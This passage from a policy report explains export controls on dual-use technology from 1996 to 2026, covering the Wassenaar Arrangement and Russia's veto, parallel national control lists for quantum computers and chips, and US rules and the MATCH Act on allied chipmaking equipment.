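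Its de minimis rule exempts small components from a partner's case-by-case approval. On 9 September 2026 Britain issued a general licence that implements the rule for British companies. They can send specified military parts to France, Germany or Spain if British content makes up no more than 20 per cent of the finished system's value, according to Mr. Sanctions' *ECJU updates OGL, adds OGEL for defence exports* (2026). The partner can then export the system to any destination that the licence does not exclude.

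If a French company builds a €50 million system with €8 million of British parts, the British share is 16 per cent and the British supplier can export the parts under the general licence. With €12 million of British parts, the share would be 24 per cent and the supplier would need another licence. The ITAR has no comparable allowance, so even a small American component can make a foreign weapon subject to American export controls.

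## The Wassenaar Arrangement and parallel national lists, 1996–2026

When the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in July 1996, its members gave up the veto over one another's sales but kept a veto over changes to the common control list. Since 2022 Russia has used that veto to keep new technologies off the list. Many other members have responded by writing much the same controls into their own laws, and since 2024 the United States has exempted countries that do so from some of its licensing requirements.

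### What replaced CoCom's veto

CoCom's members could veto one another's sales because they broadly agreed on who the adversary was. Wassenaar's members included Russia, so a veto would have let it block American exports. The Elcano Royal Institute describes Wassenaar's membership as a compromise between admitting every important supplier and keeping the group efficient. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia or China, reaches agreement more easily but leaves two large suppliers outside its rules.

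Members no longer have a veto. Each government decides alone and tells the others about certain decisions afterwards. Members report refusals of ordinary dual-use items in summaries twice a year, but they report each refusal of a sensitive item separately. The UK Government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks which entries come from Wassenaar's "Sensitive" and "Very Sensitive" lists.

If France wanted to sell a sensitive computer to a buyer that the United States had already turned down, an American objection would normally have stopped the sale under CoCom. Under Wassenaar, France can issue the licence and need only notify the other members. The United States can complain, and France may be more careful next time, but the computer will probably have shipped already.

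The control list is therefore the members' most important joint decision, and countries outside the group follow it too. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* gives Taiwan, Singapore and Israel as examples of non-members with similar controls.

### Easier terms for friendly countries

A listed item does not always need its own licence. Companies can send most dual-use items between EU member states without one, and only a short list of particularly sensitive items needs permission. They can use the EU's standing authorisation for exports to ten close partners. Wassenaar membership is not enough to qualify, since South Korea, India and Türkiye are members but are not among the ten.

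The EU can also withdraw such privileges. In May 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it removed Russia from all its general authorisations, as the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records. Russia remained a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and kept its veto.

The United States sorts countries into groups. Country Group A:1 contains most Wassenaar members but not Russia. Groups D:1 and D:5 contain countries, including China, that the United States considers a security concern or subjects to an arms embargo. The group determines whether an exporter needs a licence for a given item, how officials treat the application, and whether the exporter can use a "licence exception", which removes the need to apply.

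These arrangements count as exemptions because the item stays on the control list and only the buyer's location frees the exporter from the licence requirement. Each government decides whether to grant them without needing the agreement of other Wassenaar members.

### What Russia blocked and what still passed

The failed proposals on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing covered a long list of specialised items, many of which later appeared in national or EU law:

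- quantum computers, along with the refrigerators and amplifiers that keep them cold and read their signals;
- machines that etch circuit patterns into silicon or deposit thin layers of metal on it;
- masks and protective films for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the smallest features on chips;
- electron microscopes that can help to copy a chip's design;
- technology for gate-all-around transistors, an advanced design in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel it flows through; and
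- 3D printers for metal parts.

Russia had several reasons to object. According to CSIS, Russia values Wassenaar as a mark of international status and as a way to veto proposals that could "harm its economic or security interests". Many of the members that wanted the new controls had also imposed sanctions on Russia.

Russia was not the only cause of delay. CSIS notes that adding a technology can take up to three years, partly because the plenary meets only once a year. The European Studies Unit's *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes?* (2024), which summarises an October 2023 meeting of export control experts in Belgium, reports that Wassenaar members had also struggled to define controls on surveillance technology and to finish technical discussions on quantum computing. Even without the veto, some of the blocked controls might have arrived late.

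Members continued to agree on other changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. These decisions mostly revised existing controls, and Russia probably found them easier to accept than new controls on technologies that its industry had yet to obtain.

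Members scheduled the next plenary for December 2026 in Vienna, where they would also mark Wassenaar's thirtieth anniversary. No results had appeared by the start of that month.

### National lists from 2023

Spain was the first of several European countries to act alone. It adopted its list on 31 May 2023 and brought it into force a week later. The Netherlands and Lithuania followed within a month, though the Dutch list was also the result of a deal with Washington. More governments joined them in 2024. The table combines the European Studies Unit's dates for 2023 with a timeline from CSIS, and leaves out some general updates to national lists:

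| Date | Government | Main technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2023 | Spain | Quantum computing, 3D printing |
| 23 June 2023 | Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment |
| 28 June 2023 | Lithuania | Aircraft engines, machinery, electronic devices |
| 2 February 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, 3D printing |
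| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July 2024 | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| 6 September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around transistors, 3D printing |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | More chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, electron microscopes |
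| 3 October 2024 | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

Several of these governments presented their lists as support for common control. Britain wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system", and Japan wanted to supplement Wassenaar. Norway said its controls would work only if as many countries as possible adopted the same ones.

The early lists still differed considerably. Lithuania's covered different goods from Spain's. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* counts seven EU countries with national lists on emerging technologies and notes that these lists could differ in language, legal form and coverage. The American Chamber of Commerce in the EU complained that smaller companies had trouble with the conflicting rules.

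The differences also created a loophole inside the EU. A Spanish company that needed a licence to export a quantum computer to Asia could send it to another member state without one. If that state had no control of its own, someone there could export it to Asia without a licence. Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the European Commission, cited this risk when he argued for a single EU list.

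EU law offered only a partial remedy. The Commission publishes the national lists, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that one member state can then require a licence for items on another's list. This is optional, so a gap closes only where a government chooses to require the licence.

### An American exemption for matching controls

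In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) required a licence to export the newly listed items to any country, including allies. It also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for countries that had adopted equivalent controls on the same items.

For a quantum computer, the rule produced four levels of treatment:

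- **A country with an equivalent control on quantum computers.** The exporter can use the exception and need not apply for a licence.
- **Another country in Group A:1.** The exporter must apply, but officials presume that they will approve.
- **A country in neither Group A:1 nor Groups D:1 and D:5, such as Brazil.** Officials consider each application on its merits.
- **A country in Group D:1 or D:5, such as China.** Officials presume that they will refuse.

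An ally without a matching control therefore kept its access to American technology, but its companies faced paperwork and delays that competitors in other allied countries avoided. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also ruled out most other exemptions from the requirement, leaving only a few narrow ones, such as those for replacement parts and certain government uses.

Eligibility depends on the item. A country that controls exports of quantum computers but not of a particular etching machine qualifies only for the computers. The exception covered 24 technologies, but not every country was eligible for all of them. CSIS counted eleven countries that had qualified or were about to, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. American officials could add a country by updating a table on their website as soon as it adopted the relevant control.

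The exception resembles the benefits Washington offered countries outside CoCom under section 5(k), but it requires less of them, only that the technical terms of a country's control list substantially match the American ones. This is quick to check and easy for an ally to satisfy, but it reveals little about how strictly the ally licenses exports. Washington has some protection for American goods because the exception covers trade to and among the eligible countries, so sending the goods on to China would still need an American licence. If an ally's own quantum computer falls outside American law, the ally alone decides whether to export it.

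The rule also exempted some work already under way. American companies could continue sharing gate-all-around technology with certain partners in allied countries if their joint development or production had begun by 6 September 2024. They could also generally keep sharing it with foreign employees who already had access, but had to file annual reports for some employees from countries such as China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had made a similar allowance for contracts that predated its full-scope rule. The American exemption was harder to extend beyond its intended scope because it used a fixed date and required reports in the most sensitive cases, and because the government that wrote it also interpreted it.

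The United States did not present the new framework as a replacement for Wassenaar. American law required the government to keep seeking the same controls there, and the rule gave the new items separate numbers to distinguish them from items the regimes had agreed to control. But by March 2025, the Commerce Department under President Trump had reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced contact with foreign officials, according to SIPRI.

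### The EU adopts the blocked items

EU law bases its common list on internationally agreed controls, so Russia's veto in Vienna had also kept new items off the EU list. In January 2024 the Commission called for a way to add items that particular Wassenaar members had blocked, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. EU foreign ministers discussed possible legislation that May.

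The EU eventually found a solution within its existing law. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) relied on these commitments to add the items to the common list. The Commission adopted it on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November. Most of the items that Wassenaar had not adopted received numbers in a new 500 series, much as the United States had used a 900 series.

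This was the largest single step towards matching controls. It applied at once to all 27 EU countries. Cyprus, the only one that had never joined Wassenaar, also had to adopt controls that Russia had blocked there.

A second update followed a year later. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combined 2025 decisions by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group with further commitments by the member states. The Commission announced it on 14 September 2026, and it took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). It added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, inspecting EUV masks and cleaning single silicon wafers, as well as more kinds of advanced chip. The update drew on both systems, since the controls on ceramic composites came from the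 2025 Wassenaar plenary, while much of the chipmaking equipment did not appear in that plenary's published results.

Some EU countries still have national lists that control items the rest of the EU does not. The Commission published a new compilation of the lists in force in July 2026.

### One quantum computer, several control lists

Quantum computers show how closely governments could match their controls without a Wassenaar decision. The controls depend on two numbers. One is how many working qubits a computer has, a qubit being the basic unit of quantum information. The other is the average error in a standard operation on two neighbouring qubits. A smaller computer needs a lower error rate to count as sensitive:

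| Working qubits | Error rate at or below which controls apply |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

A computer with 150 qubits and an error rate of 0.2 per cent needs no licence under these entries, but one with 250 qubits and the same error rate does. Neither the British nor the EU entry covers quantum annealers, a different type of machine.

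The 2024 British text, *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, and the 2025 EU list contain all eight thresholds in nearly identical words. The American entry, which Base's *ECCN 4A906* reproduces, starts with the same threshold and uses the same technical terms. Such precise agreement is very unlikely to have arisen independently. The governments evidently worked from a common draft, which most plausibly came from the discussion in Wassenaar.

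The dates matched less well. Spain's controls on quantum computing began in June 2023, Britain's in the spring of 2024 and the American ones in September 2024. American exporters had until 5 November to comply for sales to countries in Group A:1. The EU-wide control began in November 2025, 29 months after Spain's. During those months, a company in an EU country without its own list could export a quantum computer that a Spanish competitor would have needed a licence to export, unless its government intervened because of the buyer or the intended use.

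The criteria for etching machines also match closely, down to a valve that switches gases in less than 300 milliseconds. Advanced chips are a different matter. Both Britain and the EU use a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 6,000, which is the threshold in both texts. (The EU regulation gives 300 trillion operations at 16 bits as another example, but that comes to only 4,800.)

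Britain's 2024 text has a second condition, that the chip can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. A chip with a score of 8,000 and a transfer rate of 500 gigabytes a second was therefore on the EU list of 2025 but not on the British list of 2024. The British entry was wider in that it included analogue processors. The EU added more chips to its list in November 2026, and Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual-use list* mentions new British regulations in 2025, so the gap may since have changed. While it lasted, a buyer could have exploited it, at least where no other control applied.

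### "Wassenaar minus one"

In January 2024, American and EU officials began discussing a more direct response to Russia's veto. The idea, which they called "Wassenaar minus one", could mean either excluding Russia or continuing without it.

Expelling Russia is close to impossible. Wassenaar has no procedure for it, and expelling a member would need the consent of all 42, including Russia. CSIS adds that an attempt might alienate other members and turn "minus one" into "minus several". Abolishing the consensus rule would also require consensus. Some of the experts who met in Belgium thought abolishing it could backfire, since governments follow the guidelines voluntarily and might ignore decisions they had voted against.

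The other members could instead set up a new regime that copies Wassenaar's lists and technical methods but lets members decide by majority. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to create its own regime. VDMA, which represents German and European engineering companies, asked only that Wassenaar's members adopt the proposals Russia had blocked.

A new regime would take years to build, and many countries' laws refer to Wassenaar's lists. European governments also worried that it would openly target China and endanger their trade. It also would not bring in the countries through which restricted goods often pass. CSIS counts fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce strict controls and nearly 150 in a "grey zone" with weak oversight.

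The case for keeping Wassenaar rests partly on its legitimacy. SIPRI points out that the regimes' controls apply to every destination and reflect shared security concerns, which makes them easier for outsiders to accept than controls aimed at one country. The regimes also give experts a place to assess new technologies and compare enforcement practices. The experts in Belgium added that it was useful to keep the main suppliers talking to each other.

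Critics of the status quo reply that governments are more likely to act alone when the list cannot keep up with technology, which weakens the common standard anyway. This argument is persuasive for quantum computers and chipmaking tools, but it does not justify giving up Wassenaar's work on lasers or ceramics, where members still reach agreement.

SIPRI instead suggests reconsidering China's stalled applications to join three of the regimes, including Wassenaar. It hopes China might then align its controls more closely with the agreed lists, though it accepts that this would be very difficult at present. Membership would also give China a veto over additions to the list, much like the one it has used against India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

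Governments kept Wassenaar and adopted the blocked controls alongside it. Some experts cited by CSIS see the American licence exception as the future of export controls, because countries can join one technology at a time. But this approach relies heavily on the United States. CSIS warned that if partners did not adopt equivalent controls, Washington might again apply its own law abroad.

### Fragmentation or coordination?

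The European Studies Unit was right in 2023 to describe the national lists as growing fragmentation. Three EU countries had adopted three different lists within a month, and goods could move freely between them and their neighbours.

By the end of 2025 the national lists looked much more coordinated. The EU's 26 Wassenaar members had adopted common controls, and Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and the United States had introduced new national ones. At least 32 of Wassenaar's 42 members therefore controlled some of the technologies that the full membership could not agree to list. The available texts of the controls on quantum computers are almost the same. These controls are plurilateral, and the American exception rewards governments for making them match.

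Parallel national lists lack Wassenaar's exchange of information. Wassenaar members have a duty to report refusals only for items on the common list. If Japan refuses to sell someone a quantum computer that only national lists cover, Wassenaar's rules do not oblige it to tell Britain, and Britain may approve the same sale without knowing about the refusal. EU members and close allies can exchange this information in other ways, but matching lists do not require them to. Countries could therefore undercut each other more often without noticing, even as their lists converge.

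The lists could also diverge again as technology changes. Wassenaar's experts worked out the quantum thresholds when American officials still participated fully in the discussions. The EU's 2026 additions are an early test of whether the other countries will keep matching one another's lists with less American involvement. If Britain, Japan and the United States adopt the new entries for wafer cleaning and molybdenum deposition within a year or so, the countries will still have a common control, but if each writes its own version, manufacturers will again face different rules for the same machine.

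## Chipmaking equipment and exemptions for allied suppliers, 2022–2026

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment needed to make them. American companies lead in several kinds of chipmaking equipment, but Chinese chipmakers also buy from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments had not yet adopted matching controls. The United States first reached a private understanding with them, then exempted them and 31 other countries when it claimed wider jurisdiction. By December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would extend American controls to an ally's equipment if the ally did not match American policy within 150 days.

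### The October 2022 controls

A chip plant needs machines for lithography, deposition and etching. In 2022 the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features. ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next most capable machines, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which print through a film of water to produce finer patterns. Tokyo Electron of Japan competed in deposition and etching with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, but ASML could still sell immersion machines there.

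The American rules required licences for listed chips, computers and equipment. They also covered many unlisted American goods if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips, and they restricted Americans from helping Chinese plants make such chips, even when no American goods were involved. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted Americans working for companies based in allied countries.

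The rules applied more readily to foreign chips than to foreign chipmaking equipment. Two new foreign direct product rules covered advanced chips and items for supercomputers, so an AI chip made in Taiwan came under American law if it was going to China. No such rule covered chipmaking equipment, so a Dutch machine was in most cases outside American law unless its American content exceeded the de minimis ceiling. American equipment makers could therefore lose Chinese orders to foreign competitors, while China lost access only to machines that no foreign company could supply.

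### The understanding of January 2023

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023 but published no text, so outsiders had to infer its contents from the national rules that followed. The United States and Japan had similarly kept the terms of their supercomputer arrangement secret in the 1980s.

Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list in July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch rules took effect that September and concentrated on deposition equipment and ASML's most advanced immersion machines. Neither government named China as the target. The three sets of rules differed in more than their lists:

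| In late 2023 | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where listed equipment needed a licence | China and other countries under an American arms embargo | Anywhere outside the EU | Anywhere, with a simpler procedure for 42 friendly destinations |
| Unlisted goods for plants making advanced chips | Licence required | No comparable rule | No comparable rule |
| Citizens' work at those plants | Licence required, with exemptions | No comparable rule | No comparable rule |

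A Dutch or Japanese company could therefore supply an advanced Chinese plant with unlisted equipment, or service machines it had already sold there, in cases where an American competitor needed a licence.

The lists also differed on particular machines. A lithography machine's overlay is the error in aligning one layer of a chip with the layer below. The Dutch rules covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to plants making advanced chips. Two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, fell between the two limits. Washington claimed authority over them by setting their de minimis ceiling for American content at zero.

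For almost a year, ASML needed an American licence, but not a Dutch one, to sell those models to some Chinese plants. In September 2024 the Netherlands added the models to its own control list, and ASML could apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government had regained the licensing decision by accepting the American definition of what to control. In April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment to the list. The allies' lists were converging, with the Netherlands generally following American changes months or years later.

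### Two wider claims and an exemption for 33 countries

By late 2024 American officials had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology. On 2 December the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment.

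One, which can be called the equipment rule, covers the most advanced machines. It brings a foreign machine under American law if:

1. the machine belongs to one of the listed types;
2. its maker used specified American technology or a plant that depends on such technology, or the machine contains a part from such a plant; and
3. the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the machine is going to China or another country under an American arms embargo.

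The second condition excludes very little, because the bureau presumes that every chip factory uses at least one qualifying American tool. A machine that contains even one chip therefore raises a "red flag", which the seller must resolve before shipping. The bureau also set the de minimis ceiling at zero for listed machines that contain an American chip.

The other, the named-company rule, covers a wider range of less advanced equipment, but only for companies marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List, the American list of foreign companies subject to licence requirements because of security concerns. The rule also applies if such a company is only an intermediary, or if the machine will become part of equipment the company has ordered.

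The bureau then exempted exporters in 33 countries from most of the resulting licence requirements. The countries, listed in Supplement No. 4 to Part 742 of the American regulations, are 25 EU members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. The exemption for the most advanced machines excludes exporters whose ultimate parent is based in China or another embargoed country, so a Chinese company cannot qualify by opening a subsidiary in one of the 33.

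An exporter in any other country can still avoid the equipment rule's licence requirement if that country's government lists the machine in its own export controls and applies the same licensing policy as the United States. This test is stricter than the one for the American licence exception of September 2024, which mainly compared control lists.

The bureau said it exempted the 33 named countries because they belonged to multilateral regimes and had the authority to control the key equipment. They did not have to use that authority, so a listed country could leave a machine uncontrolled and its exporters would still be exempt. This risk was minor in countries that make no such machines, but it mattered much more in the Netherlands and Japan, where Washington was relying on governments that had already tightened their controls under pressure.

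South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are missing from the list. South Korea belongs to all four regimes, so membership cannot explain its absence. It had less extensive controls on chipmaking equipment than Japan or the Netherlands, and the US government may have left it off to give it a reason to adopt more.

### One machine, shipped from two countries

Suppose a Dutch company builds a $10 million deposition machine of a type the equipment rule covers and wants to sell it to a chipmaker in Shanghai. The machine has no American parts, but it contains control chips from a factory in Taiwan that uses American tools.

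The machine has no American content by value, so the ordinary de minimis rule does not bring the sale under American law. The equipment rule does, because of the chips. But the company needs no American licence under that rule, because the machine ships from the Netherlands, which is on the list of 33. If the machine is on the Dutch list, the Dutch government alone decides whether to allow the export. If it is not, the company may be able to ship it without any licence.

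If a South Korean company builds the same machine and ships it from South Korea, the company needs an American licence unless South Korea lists the machine and applies the American licensing policy. If the buyer is not making advanced chips, supercomputers or chipmaking equipment, American officials judge the application on its merits. Otherwise they apply stricter standards from the earlier rules.

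The South Korean company might do better to open a Dutch subsidiary and export from there. The equipment rule's exemption depends on where the exporter is, as long as its ultimate parent is not based in an embargoed country. The named-company rule also considers the parent's nationality, which produces some odd results:

| Exporter | American licence for an advanced machine going to any Chinese buyer | American licence for less advanced equipment going to a footnote 5 company |
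|---|---|---|
| Dutch company in the Netherlands | No | No |
| South Korean company in South Korea | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Only for one middle category, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Taiwanese company in Taiwan | Yes, unless Taiwan has equivalent controls | Yes |
| Dutch-owned company in Singapore | Yes, unless Singapore has equivalent controls | Only for the middle category |
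| American-owned company in Singapore | Yes, unless Singapore has equivalent controls | Yes |

An American company with a factory in Singapore therefore faces tighter American restrictions on sales to these Chinese buyers than a Dutch competitor with a factory there.

The December rule contained other exemptions for companies' supply chains. A temporary licence, due to run until the end of 2026, let Chinese suppliers receive less sensitive American items to make parts for equipment companies based in the United States or in allied and partner countries. Another exemption let one company on the Entity List keep buying equipment for older types of chip. The seller had to notify the bureau 45 days before shipping, report the equipment's installation and confirm every year that the plant was not using it for advanced chips.

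No list of exempt countries applied to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that AI processors need. The leading producers are South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung. The bureau required licences for sales to China, with a presumption of refusal for Chinese buyers. A narrow exception allowed shipments of some less dense memory to plants that would package it with other chips, as long as someone accounted for the finished products.

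### South Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

The 2022 controls also threatened allied companies as buyers. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, has a plant in Nanjing. These plants needed American tools, spare parts and technical support, and some of their products were advanced enough to fall under the controls.

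In October 2022 the United States gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year authorisations to keep supplying their Chinese plants. In October 2023 it made Samsung and SK Hynix "validated end-users", which let suppliers send approved items to their Chinese plants indefinitely without individual licences. TSMC's Nanjing plant received the same status in 2024. Because the authorisations were granted to companies, they did not depend on whether South Korea or Taiwan adopted American-style controls.

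The Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it was withdrawing the status from the Samsung and SK Hynix plants, and it soon told TSMC that its Nanjing plant would lose it too. All three withdrawals took effect on 31 December. The department argued that American-owned plants had no such privilege and that the authorisations put American companies at a disadvantage. It said it intended to license what the plants needed for their existing operations, but not to license expansion or upgrades to their technology.

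Annual licences for 2026 replaced the open-ended authorisations. The plants could keep operating, so the companies kept most of the immediate benefit, but Washington could now reconsider their supplies every year. Losing the assurance they needed for long-term investment was serious even if the government never refused a request, because chip plants take years to build and pay for.

### The MATCH Act as introduced

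In April 2026 Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It would require allied suppliers to adopt American policy or accept American jurisdiction over their exports. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covered equipment that no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, could produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The minimum list included:

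- all immersion DUV lithography machines, whatever their overlay;
- machines that etch at very low temperatures;
- machines that deposit cobalt; and
- deposition and etching tools for the vertical connections in stacked chips.

Allied governments would have to block exports and servicing of this equipment throughout the countries of concern. They would also have to block exports of a much wider range of goods, including any foreign item with some controlled American content, to plants that made advanced chips or had links to certain Chinese companies. Other controls with the same practical effect would qualify.

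Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials would identify the equipment and plants, and within 90 days they would brief Congress on their talks with allies. Within 150 days they would have to certify that every allied supplier had matched the controls, or name the countries that had not.

For a country on that list, the United States would claim jurisdiction over the covered equipment and apply a policy of denial. It could do this directly or by restricting what foreign manufacturers did with essential American components. It would also block exports from that country to the covered plants. Under the servicing clause, if any ally failed to match the controls, American licence requirements would apply to servicing at covered plants by engineers from every country.

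Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps to comply. They could lift the controls on a country's exports after it matched American policy, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its own policy. The act would expire after five years.

In the earlier example, the Dutch company currently needs only the Dutch government's approval to sell its machine to Shanghai. If the MATCH Act covered the machine and the Netherlands adopted matching controls, the Dutch government would have to refuse the sale. If the Netherlands did not adopt them, the U.S. government would refuse it instead. Either way, the Dutch government would lose its discretion to permit the sale.

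Baumgartner soon offered a softer version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) changed several terms:

| | As introduced | Amendment of 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licensing policy for exports | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
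| Middle category of equipment | Presumed to be covered | Only certain lithography machines automatically covered |

The amendment also explicitly allowed officials to remove existing licence exemptions for allied suppliers. The exemption for the 33 listed countries was an obvious candidate. Washington had granted it without testing each country's controls, but a country could now lose it by failing a new test.

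### The sponsors' case and the Dutch objection

The sponsors argued that China was exploiting gaps between allies' controls and that companies in all supplier countries should face the same rules. One sponsor, John Moolenaar, chaired the House select committee on China, which reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought about $38 billion of equipment from the five largest makers in 2024. This was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and about 39 per cent of the makers' combined sales.

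These figures show how much equipment China could still buy under the controls, but not how much of it came from allies, because three of the five companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are American. China's share of sales at ASML, an allied supplier, rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024. Some of that increase came from ASML filling old orders, and much of the equipment was for less advanced chips.

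The committee's stronger evidence was that foreign equipment makers had sold to some Chinese companies that American rules barred American suppliers from serving. Such sales undercut the American suppliers, even if they were legal in the seller's country. The December 2024 exemption allowed them, because a Dutch company could supply a footnote 5 company in cases where its American competitor needed a licence. Washington had accepted this gap to avoid a dispute with its allies, and it later became an argument for withdrawing the exemption.

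The Dutch government called it unacceptable for the law to extend American restrictions beyond US borders, according to the South Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The objection concerns who has authority over Dutch exports, so it would remain even if the two governments agreed on which machines to restrict. The Netherlands can also point out that it has repeatedly tightened its own controls, but those controls still allowed some sales that the law's sponsors wanted to stop.

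European governments successfully resisted a similar American claim during the 1982 pipeline dispute, but Washington has more leverage over ASML. The company's lithography machines use light sources that it makes in California, so the United States can restrict a part that every new machine needs. The April amendment directed officials to consider controls on deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers. The MATCH Act would also give the executive less discretion over penalties than the Battle Act did, because a waiver under the new act could delay the penalty but not cancel it.

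The two governments still cooperated elsewhere while the dispute over the bill continued. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*.

### The defence bill of December 2026

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Attaching contested measures to a defence bill is useful because Congress passes one almost every year.

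On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a negotiated compromise between the House and Senate versions. 부산일보 reported that the text gave the Commerce Department 150 days to issue rules and would extend American controls to equipment from allies that did not match them. The text named ASML's immersion DUV machines and advanced machines for hybrid bonding and thermo-compression bonding, two ways of joining chips together.

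More allies stand to lose business if export controls cover bonding machines. The Dutch company Besi is a leading maker of hybrid bonding equipment, and South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor is a leading maker of thermo-compression bonders. South Korea could therefore come under pressure as an equipment supplier as well as an owner of plants in China.

South Korea's chipmakers did obtain protection for their existing plants in China. The negotiated text excludes a plant there from the new countrywide equipment controls if it exists when the act becomes law and a company based outside the countries of concern continues to own and operate it. This covers the existing Samsung and SK Hynix plants and should cover TSMC's on the same terms. Both April versions contained a similar exclusion. The exclusion would not protect a new plant, or an old one after a sale to a Chinese company. It also would not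 restore validated end-user status, so the plants would still depend on licences under existing American rules.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the equipment provisions were weaker than in the original bill. The negotiators had kept the original 150-day deadline, so they probably narrowed the range of machines covered or relaxed the requirement to refuse licences.

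The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes much of the package's momentum to a Senate hearing at which lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips to China. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved the three measures before that hearing, and his approval allowed negotiators to include them.

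On 9 December Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, but neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. If it became law by the end of December, the 150 days would expire by the end of May 2027.

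## Advanced chips and AI models, from country tiers to bilateral deals, 2022–2026

American companies design most of the advanced chips used to train AI models, and TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan with American tools. The US government can therefore claim authority over them in any country under the foreign direct product rule, and it depends less on other suppliers' agreement than it does with chipmaking equipment. It began refusing the chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the Gulf states, fearing that chips sold there might reach China. Allies and partners have since wanted to know how many chips they can buy and on what terms. President Biden tried to settle this with a single worldwide rule, which President Trump dropped in favour of negotiating with individual governments.

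### How American rules measure a chip

The rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), a score that Britain and the EU also use. TPP is a chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The calculation uses whichever bit length gives the highest result and counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Nvidia's H200 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. The older H100 has the same score.

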